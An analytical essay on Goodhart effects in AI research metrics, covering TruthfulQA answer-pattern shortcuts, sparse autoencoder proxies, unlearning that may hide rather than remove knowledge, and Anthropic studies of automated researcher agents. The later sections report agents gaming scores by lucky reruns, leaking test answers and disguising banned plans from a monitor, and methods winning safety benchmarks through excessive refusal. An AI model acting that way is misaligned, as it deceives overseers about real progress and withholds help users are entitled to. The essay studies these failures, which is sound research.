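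The correlations are also uncertain and depend on the choice of models. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have an approximate 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.7, but eight of them were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. IFEval's correlation with capability was 0.58 among chat models but 0.17 among base models. For the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation was −0.37 among chat models and 0.31 among base models. A benchmark's makers therefore can't measure its correlation with capability once and rely on that figure permanently.

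If funders or reviewers began to reward low correlations with capability, the correlation would become another target. Suppose a team drafts ten versions of a benchmark, each with a true correlation of 0.60, and tests them on 26 models. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent, the lowest estimate will be about 0.34 on average. The team can then present that version as distinct from capability. In practice, the errors would be partly correlated because the team tests every version on the same models, so the lowest estimate would be closer to 0.60 on average.

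Choosing a different metric can have a larger effect. For R-Judge, a team could reduce the correlation from 0.71 to 0.16, using the same model answers, by reporting only how often models recognise safe records. A model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on that metric. R-Judge's official metric, the F1 score, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. A model that called every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

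### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance. Language models learn by imitating human text, so a better imitator might repeat more misconceptions, and in the original experiments the larger models did tend to be less truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore considered scaling alone less promising than training models to do something other than imitate web text.

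By 2024 the relationship had reversed, at least for the multiple-choice version and the models that Ren and colleagues tested. The correlation with capability was 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models, so chat training can't be the whole explanation. When chat models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, truthfulness alone had a correlation of 0.33 with capability, but this rose to 0.73 when the score also required the answers to be informative. A model needs knowledge to give a useful true answer, but it can avoid falsehoods just by replying "I have no comment".

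The multiple-choice version was also widely used. In the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) reports 202 Google Scholar results that mention TruthfulQA together with one of its two multiple-choice scores. Prominent papers used the format, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Turner examined 256 of the questions and found that simple patterns in the answer options often revealed the right answer.

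One pattern is that an option must be wrong if it implies another, because only one can be correct. For example, when a question asks whether water can be turned into wine, the option saying that Jesus did so implies the option saying that it can be done, so the first can be ruled out. Another pattern is that the correct option is often unlike the others. For a question about staring at one's reflection in a lake, the wrong options include drowning, dying and falling in love with oneself, while the correct one is that nothing happens.

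Random guessing gets about 22 percent of the 256 questions right, and picking the odd one out gets 73 percent. Combining both patterns could in theory reach 79.6 percent, although TurnTrout notes that a labelling mistake may make this a slight overestimate. When he had a language model apply the two rules without seeing the questions, it got 67 percent right. GPT-4 had scored 60 percent on its release, with access to the questions.

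A model could benefit from this shortcut without being trained on TruthfulQA. General practice at reasoning about exam options could raise its score without making it any less likely to repeat misconceptions in conversation. This is one way general capability could raise scores, but the shortcut's existence doesn't prove that models use it. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, accept that the format may inflate scores. They say their earlier tests suggested that models weren't relying much on such patterns, though newer models might.

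Their new version offers one correct and one incorrect answer, matched in length and format where possible. According to Turner's post, scores on it correlate closely with scores on the original. This correlation makes it less likely that the shortcuts determined which models looked most truthful. It doesn't establish that either version measures truthfulness, because scores on two tests of general ability would also correlate closely.

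## Two research areas built around a convenient measure: sparse autoencoders and unlearning

Research on sparse autoencoders and on unlearning offers more direct evidence than TruthfulQA does about whether a shared measure tracks its goal. In both areas, many groups competed on one convenient score, and later studies tested the resulting methods on something closer to the goal.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

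Each number in a language model's activations usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, so people can't read much from it directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the whole list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it has learned. Researchers call these directions latents, and hope that each one stands for a single concept the model uses. An encoder decides how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the active ones to rebuild the original list. If *x* is the original list, *x̂* the rebuilt one and *z* the activity of the latents, training minimizes

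loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on *z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Some designs fix the number of active latents instead of penalizing it. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't mark an SAE's latents right or wrong. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposing new designs mostly argued from the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, on the grounds that a better SAE should have a lower error at the same L0. This comparison is easy to make and needs no labelled data, but an SAE can do well on it without explaining anything. For example, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store one latent for every possible input and reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1.

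Researchers quickly produced new sparse autoencoder designs that competed on this measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them within about three months in 2024.

### Better reconstruction and practical tasks

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Besides reconstruction, the metrics test whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to, whether single latents detect known concepts, and whether researchers can edit one concept without disturbing others.

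Large differences in reconstruction did predict differences on other metrics. The original design, ReLU, reconstructed activations worst and also scored below all the others on four further metrics. Among the newer designs, the ranking on the usual measure poorly predicted the ranking on other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of generality at once, reconstructed activations less well than two rivals, TopK and BatchTopK. Yet within the usual range of L0, it did best on five of the eight metrics. These results come from one small language model, Gemma-2-2B. In an even smaller model, Matryoshka's advantage on one of those metrics disappeared.

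Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on training probes on a model's activations, a task that people care about for its own sake. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods to choose from and then with SAE-based probes added, to measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

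They then ordered the eight designs by publication date. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same study, concludes that the newer designs' gains in reconstruction don't seem to have transferred to probing. With only eight designs and widely scattered results, the study can't rule out a modest improvement, though it provides some evidence against a large one.

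Some earlier successes also depended on weak baselines. SAE probes that combined information from every token beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6 percent of the tasks, up from 2.2 percent. When the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. A field that publishes methods because they beat a baseline also rewards researchers who happen to choose a weak one.

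Results on steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to influence what it writes, are more mixed. *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call *Steering LLMs?* (2026) a partial rebuttal. They used labelled texts to match latents to concepts and set the intervention strength separately for each latent. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers selected and used the latents, which a better dictionary would not have fixed.

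### Separating training from selection

Reconstruction error is part of every SAE's training loss, so bad latents could be a Goodhart effect within the model that has little to do with competition between research groups.

A hypothetical example shows how training can go wrong. Suppose a language model has one direction for flattery and another for stated opinions, at right angles and equally strong, and half of all flattering texts also state an opinion. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If its flattery latent points along the flattery direction, the error is 0 for flattery alone and 1 when an opinion comes with it, an average of 0.5. If the latent points halfway between the two directions, the error is 0.5 for flattery alone and 0 for the combination, an average of 0.25. Minimizing the error therefore favors the halfway latent, which no longer represents flattery.

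The two concepts occur together half of the time in this example, but any share above zero gives the same result. If a share *p* of flattering texts state an opinion, tilting the correct latent by a small angle θ, in radians, lowers the average error by about 2*p*θ. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct latent even if it starts there.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove more generally that if L0 is below the true number of active concepts, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In one of their simulations, 50 known concepts generated the data, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to an L0 of 5 reached an error of 2.73 by mixing concepts, while the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. This would happen even if only one group trained a single SAE, so by the earlier test it is an in-model effect.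 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also estimate that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Their estimate relies on another proxy, but that proxy agreed with the best L0 for probing in Gemma-2-2B.

Comparing designs by the same error adds a second pressure in the same direction. A training method that always found the correct dictionary would do worse than its competitors at low L0 on the usual plot, which would give reviewers a reason to reject it.

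Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a case where choosing a design by its reconstruction would have missed the better one. They trained four designs on data generated from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. In *SAEBench*, one of those three, BatchTopK, reconstructed real activations better than TopK at low L0. It is unclear how far the simulation applies to language models, since it packs 3,200 concepts into only 100 dimensions.

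The bit counts used earlier suggest that training had more opportunity to cause harm than the choice among published designs. Picking one of eight designs takes at most 3 bits, while the SAEs in *SAEBench* trained on 500 million tokens each. Like other counts of finished methods, this count understates the whole search, because authors also try variants before they publish.

Some researchers probably tried SAE variants that gave cleaner latents but worse reconstruction, and never published them. If those variants do better on practical tasks than the published designs, selection by the shared measure led the field to discard better methods. If they do equally badly, SAEs are an ordinary method that fell short of expectations. *SAEBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues tested only published designs, so their results can't settle which is true.

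A field-level effect in the strict sense also requires that the measure became less informative as groups competed on it. Reconstruction fits that pattern, because it was informative about the first large improvement, from ReLU to its successors, and much less informative about later, smaller ones. But the same pattern would appear if reconstruction had only ever been able to detect large differences.

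The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is the closest example of a dropped variant. Researchers selecting strictly by reconstruction would have rejected it, although it did better on most other metrics. It was published anyway, and other researchers soon praised it, which suggests that the field did not apply the reconstruction measure very strictly.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them as its two main goals. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team explained why they were giving such work lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs help probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with kinds of jailbreak absent from the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, were nearly perfect even on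 the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not win this comparison. In his view, the experiment tests whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. A commenter on the post about Kantamneni and colleagues' study similarly argued that an ideal SAE would be extremely valuable for understanding how a model computes its answers but could still lose at probing. The objection is sound because nobody knows how an ideal SAE would score. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had changed his mind because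 of several failed applications and known defects in SAEs, not because of this experiment alone.

Smith and colleagues speculate that interpretability researchers had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They also recommend much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs", which means repeatedly changing a design and keeping whatever improves the trade-off. These are separate criticisms. By their account, the best justification for the large investment was the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability. That hope can explain why so many people worked on SAEs, while the reconstruction measure mainly influenced which SAEs they built. So the over-investment, if it happened, would not by itself be a field-level Goodhart effect.

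The team still wanted measurable goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for objective proxy tasks connected to concrete safety goals. It should be harder to do well on these tasks without achieving anything useful, but they are still proxies, and groups could start to compete on them too.

### Checks on the new measures in 2026

By 2026 *SAEBench* had become the standard suite for comparing SAEs, and researchers had begun to test the metrics themselves. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with restricted training. Some kept the encoder or the latents' directions fixed at random values, while others let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. If the metrics detect whether an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, normal SAEs should score much higher than these.

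| Measure | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a concept | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are so small that a good score isn't enough evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The limit on movement is fairly loose, though. Each latent can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so an SAE of this kind can still learn something about the data.

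In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the suite's metrics. Two of them, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), failed badly. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On simulated data with known concepts, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At one TPP setting, scores averaged 0.094, but a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.083. SCR and TPP were among the five of eight metrics on which Matryoshka led in 2025, so the evidence for that lead is now weaker.

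Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, every seed produced a different winner. Progress on SAEs comes mostly from small comparisons like this, and later work builds on the winner. Because luck with a random seed doesn't carry over to the next design, choosing winners this way would mostly waste effort rather than move the field steadily in a bad direction. The most reliable metric that used labelled concepts was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, which suggests that larger tests could fix part of the problem.

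The SAE community corrected itself fairly quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results about 16 months after the first of the eight designs. Many of the critics had worked on SAEs themselves. Nanda co-authored BatchTopK, Matryoshka, *SAEBench* and both negative studies of probing, and Chanin co-authored *SAEBench* before auditing it. This speaks well of their honesty, but because the main studies share authors, counting them overstates how much independent evidence there is. A similar field without a few senior researchers willing to test their own work might have taken much longer.

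The correction was also incomplete. *EIS XIII*, a commentary on Anthropic's SAE research as of May 2024, had already objected that the work had not shown SAEs to be more useful in practice than baselines. The field adopted a broader set of measures in 2025, but an audit did not recommend against two of them until 14 months later.

### Unlearning and what remains

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, without damaging the rest. Researchers usually score it by whether the model's accuracy falls on questions about the unwanted subject and stays high on other subjects. The unlearning metric in *SAEBench* works this way. It uses biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark on which a model can also look safe just because it is weak.

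A model may score low on such questions because it has lost the knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but no longer shows it in its answers. Suppose a model gets 60 percent right on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25 percent. One method removes half of the knowledge, so accuracy falls to about 42 percent. Another leaves the knowledge intact but makes the model answer these questions at random, so accuracy falls to 25 percent. The second method is rated better, and if groups copy the best-rated method, the field moves towards hiding knowledge, even though everyone reported their results honestly.

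In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this difference. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. If the models answered correctly, the knowledge must have remained in their parameters. The models recovered 88 percent of their pre-unlearning accuracy on information learned in their original training. The share of knowledge recovered can be somewhat lower, because some correct answers are guesses. In the four-option example, 88 percent of the original accuracy would be about 53 percent, which corresponds to roughly four-fifths of the original knowledge once guesses are excluded.

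The same study suggests that the choice of benchmark can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Some evaluations teach a model new information and then try to remove it. Deeb and Roger's results indicate that this may be easier than removing what the model learned in its original training. If the field standardized on such evaluations, it could make progress on the benchmark but much less on removing dangerous knowledge.

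*Position* (2024) argues that many unlearning benchmarks share properties that can make them misleading measures of progress. Its examples attack particular methods, but it stresses that the weakness lies in the benchmarks.

These findings show that the usual score was a poor measure of removal, but not that competition between researchers made it a worse one. Many unlearning methods train directly on text about the unwanted subject, pushing the model to predict that text badly or to reply that it doesn't know. That training could teach a model to hide knowledge even if only one group worked on the problem, so unlearning research, like SAE research, mixes the effects of training within a model with the effects of selection across the field.

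The 88 percent figure doesn't show whether the field selected for methods that hide knowledge or whether removing knowledge is simply an unsolved problem. To test this, researchers could take methods from several years, including ones that few people adopted, and compare their original benchmark scores with how much knowledge later returned. If the most widely copied methods hid more knowledge than neglected ones with worse scores, the field would have selected for hiding. If nearly all the knowledge returned after every method, the problem would be that no method removes it.

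Unlearning research shows less sign of changing course than SAE research does. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen methods for models deployed as agents, observes that methods which alter a model's parameters still rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it knows. Other methods instead intervene while the model is running, for example by changing its input or activations. These preserve the model's general abilities, but may suppress its answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Testing models as agents goes further than question sets, since an agent can also reveal knowledge through its actions. But a model may act as if it has forgotten something it still knows, so a better score on these tests would also need a check like Deeb and Roger's.

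## Teams of automated researchers competing on an alignment score

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders and unlearning rarely publish the variants that scored badly, so it is hard to tell what those fields lost by selecting on one score. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 recorded every attempt. Both used automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose a training method, run the experiment, read the score and try again. Several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, posted their results to a shared forum and tried to raise the same score.

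In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on training a strong model with only a weak teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five agents, with each team trying to reduce one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Each team is a small research community with the four ingredients of an optimizer. The agents try different methods, a shared score ranks the methods, other agents extend the leaders' code, and the next round starts from there. A team in the August study scored about 150 methods in two days or less.

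The teams only partly resemble a human research field. Every agent in a team runs on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the first study and Claude Opus 4.8 in the second, so nine agents probably have fewer independent ideas and share more mistakes than nine human groups would. One company chose the problems, the scores, the rules and the budget. The agents have no careers, so neither study can test whether hiring and promotion spread careless methods, as they do in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. The agents also record their failures, which human researchers have little reason to publish. The studies can therefore test only the part of the field-level effect that comes from comparing and copying methods by score.

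### A strong student with a weak teacher

The first study scored methods by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes. The research group EleutherAI points out that a strong model that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0. A good method therefore has to keep the strong model from learning its teacher's errors.

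The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' working environments. An agent could submit predictions to a server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data. The rest came from two other collections and served as an out-of-distribution test, which checks whether a method also works on data unlike its training data.

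Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the fully supervised model 90 percent, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 67 percent accuracy and 0.97 to 89 percent.

The contest was uneven because the agents put in far more hours, could invent methods while Wen and colleagues tuned existing ones, and had the test score to guide them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing a method rather than judging it.

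Still, ordinary luck can't explain a lead of 0.74. If the test had 2,000 items and the fully supervised model was 30 points more accurate than the teacher, sampling noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 in PGR, and the best of 100 equally good methods would score about 0.08 too high. A search that learns from each score can inflate its result by more than this, as the worst-case theory of repeated submissions allows, so results on other tasks are a better check of whether the lead is real.

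Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' leading methods on checking mathematics solutions and checking computer code, two tasks not used to select the methods. They could adjust settings but not change the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code, so part of its high score on chat data came from a property of that task.

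A trial in Anthropic's production training system was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using a different set of preferences about helpfulness, and the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's initial judgements was too simple and that the idea itself could still work. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes another with a PGR of 0.93, so it seems nobody tried the best one at production scale. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence about the others, but it fits Wen and colleagues' observation that the agents tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they work with.

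### Shortcuts that work on new problems

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right, or simply ran the code to check it. Some trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next generation. Others inferred the correct answers to a few test items by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions.

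None of the authors had predicted these shortcuts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions was not a practical remedy, because the agents budgeted them more carefully. Only a very strict limit, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, suppressed the shortcuts.

A new test set exposes gains from lucky seeds and leaked answers, which don't help on other items, but it may not expose methods that exploit a pattern in the data. On mathematics and code, such methods also did well on the out-of-distribution test, probably because the new problems contained the same pattern. If candidate solutions agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong, the most common answer will tend to be correct on contest problems as well as on ordinary ones. In the three-part score, this gain belongs to the metric-specific part, and it persisted on a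 test that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because such tricks were harder to use on it, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

An agent working alone could have found any of these shortcuts, so they are not in themselves field-level effects. They could contribute to one if other agents saw a high score on the forum and copied the method without knowing why it scored well.

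### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues made the score harder to exploit. Each team worked on one of ten alignment failures, in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before it saw any result. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and answers from more capable models. The agent then trained its model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

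Three to five benchmarks made up the score for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40 percent but a geometric mean of 15 percent. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks at all, its total is zero.

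Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The hidden benchmark was a separate test for eight of the failures, but for power seeking and privacy it was another part of a benchmark the agents had already used, which is an easier test.

Chen and colleagues then picked, from the leading methods for each failure, the one with the best hidden score and audited the resulting model with Petri. Because the hidden benchmark had helped choose the method, Petri was the only test in the main experiments that played no part in selection. An auditing agent invented new scenarios lasting one, three or five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, and the improvement also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

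This counts against the more pessimistic predictions about shared metrics. The agents competed with and copied each other, were rewarded only for their scores, and still found methods that improved behaviour on tests they had never optimized for. However, Petri is not a fully independent judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model that devised the methods. Chen and colleagues also told the auditor to look for the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The audit therefore tests whether the improvement extends to new situations, but not whether the benchmarks define deception or sycophancy well.

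### One benchmark or several

The methods carried over to other benchmarks only when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. In a separate experiment, one team competed on a single prompt injection benchmark, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0 percent on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9 percent on a third, where the model did worse than before training.

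Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each competed on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 percent of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2 percent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 percent on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three scores the team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

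According to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, one of the three unseen scores was the share of harmless requests the model still answers. The average therefore mixes resistance to attacks with helpfulness, and a method that made a model refuse more requests of every kind could raise resistance while lowering helpfulness. The prompt injection result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only one team.

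Refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check on unnecessary refusals closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 percent. In the worst case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests; passing required at least 58 percent. Without this check, methods that made the models much less useful would probably have led both benchmarks.

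Combining several benchmarks with a geometric mean makes the score harder to game, because a trick that works on only one benchmark does not raise the score if the others stay at their baselines. Suppose that one method in ten exploits a weakness in any given benchmark, independently of the others. Only one method in 10,000 would then exploit all four benchmarks in a set. A real change in behaviour can raise all four at once, so it becomes a more likely explanation for a high score. This protection disappears if the benchmarks share a weakness, such as rewarding refusal.

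The benchmarks don't need to come from different research groups. For deception, the agents competed on three parts of a single benchmark, MASK, and their method still carried over to another benchmark and to Petri. The variety of situations seems to matter more than the number of published tests. The study doesn't show how much variety is enough, because teams had either one benchmark or three to five, and none had two.

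### The upper half of the leaderboard

Beating an untrained model is a low bar for a field that has to choose among many trained ones. A better question is whether the highest-ranked method is safer than an average one. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri's judge rated the models from 1 to 10, with lower ratings for safer behaviour:

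| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| At or near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. For prompt injection, it gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method, although each rating is uncertain by about 0.6 points, which could hide a small difference.

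Sampling noise alone would not produce this pattern. In the three-part score with normal distributions, the expected true gain rises in proportion to the score, so moving from the middle to the top should help about as much as moving from the bottom to the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative once a method does fairly well on them, which would be an extremal Goodhart effect. But models this small may not be able to become much safer with only 30 minutes of training, or the benefit may keep growing too slowly for the audit to detect. Chen and colleagues present the pattern as a question rather than a result because it rests on four methods for each of two failures.

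The score also missed a likely loss of ability. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model's 95 percent interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which in practice required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, all ten reported methods scored lower than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if the ten results were independent and the methods had no effect, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

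### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method. Humans submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the humans could not revise their methods after seeing a score. They also note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

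This bias matters more for some failures than for others. The benchmarks average about 200 examples each. Suppose the score combines four of them, the untrained model gets half the examples right, and every method closes 40 percent of the gap. The noise in the total would then be about 3 percentage points, and the best of 150 equally good methods would gain around 9 points by luck. Those 9 points are small compared with the 82 percent of the gap that the best method closed for deception, but they are a third of the 26 percent for sycophancy. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in merit and models trained from the same starting point make many of the same mistakes.

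Some agents tried to exploit this noise. After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one flagged entry, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

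If the monitor caught most of the cheating, as Anthropic cautiously believes, then cheating explains very little of the agents' success. But picking the best of 150 different methods exploits the same noise as rerunning one method 150 times and keeping the best score. Only the reruns count as cheating under the rules, though a community that adopts the winning method can be misled in either case.

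### How the agents' ideas converged

In the first study, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when all ideas belong to one family and increases as the ideas spread more evenly. In one team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents in another team received no directions, soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, and made slower progress. Their best PGR was a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline, while the team with assigned directions reached 0.97.

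Copying is only one possible cause of this collapse. Nine copies of the same language model would probably favour similar ideas even if they never saw each other's results. Human researchers in a field differ more to begin with, but they read the same influential papers.

Published work strongly influenced the methods that agents proposed in the second study. For sycophancy, 98 percent of proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on earlier published work. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from training the model to imitate example answers to using preference optimization once it proved more successful.

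Assigning different starting ideas had no lasting effect on the diversity of methods in this study. On jailbreaks, teams whose five agents started from five different human ideas initially had 1.9 bits of diversity, compared with 1.5 bits for teams that started from a single human idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, both kinds of team were close to 0.4 bits, the diversity of a set in which 92 percent of methods belong to one family and 8 percent to another. Starting from different ideas didn't improve the final scores either. The agents were allowed to abandon their initial idea if another clearly worked better, and they could all see which method was scoring highest.

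Convergence is harmless if the agents settle on the best method, but the score alone can't show whether they did. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches, one for power seeking and one for sycophancy, that accepted only methods an AI judge considered surprising. On power seeking, the winning method matched the usual winner's score and was far safer in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, the new winner scored higher than the usual one but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. Each search was run only once, however, so either result could be luck.

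### When Petri becomes the score

In three other experiments, Chen and colleagues gave Petri a different role. Its ratings became the score that the agents tried to improve.

Two of these experiments used larger open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and Petri rated every submission on ten kinds of harm. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Additional checks rejected models that refused too many harmless requests, showed signs of recognizing the test, wrote gibberish or became significantly worse on any kind of harm.

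The agents could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more. For the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed the check on refusals. The highest-scoring of them would have scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the accepted winner. The winner only just passed, because the lower end of its 95 percent interval for unnecessary refusals was exactly at the limit. When agents submit hundreds of models, some that refuse slightly too often will pass a noisy check by luck, and their extra refusals help them win. Selection can then exploit the check too, although in this case the excess was tiny.

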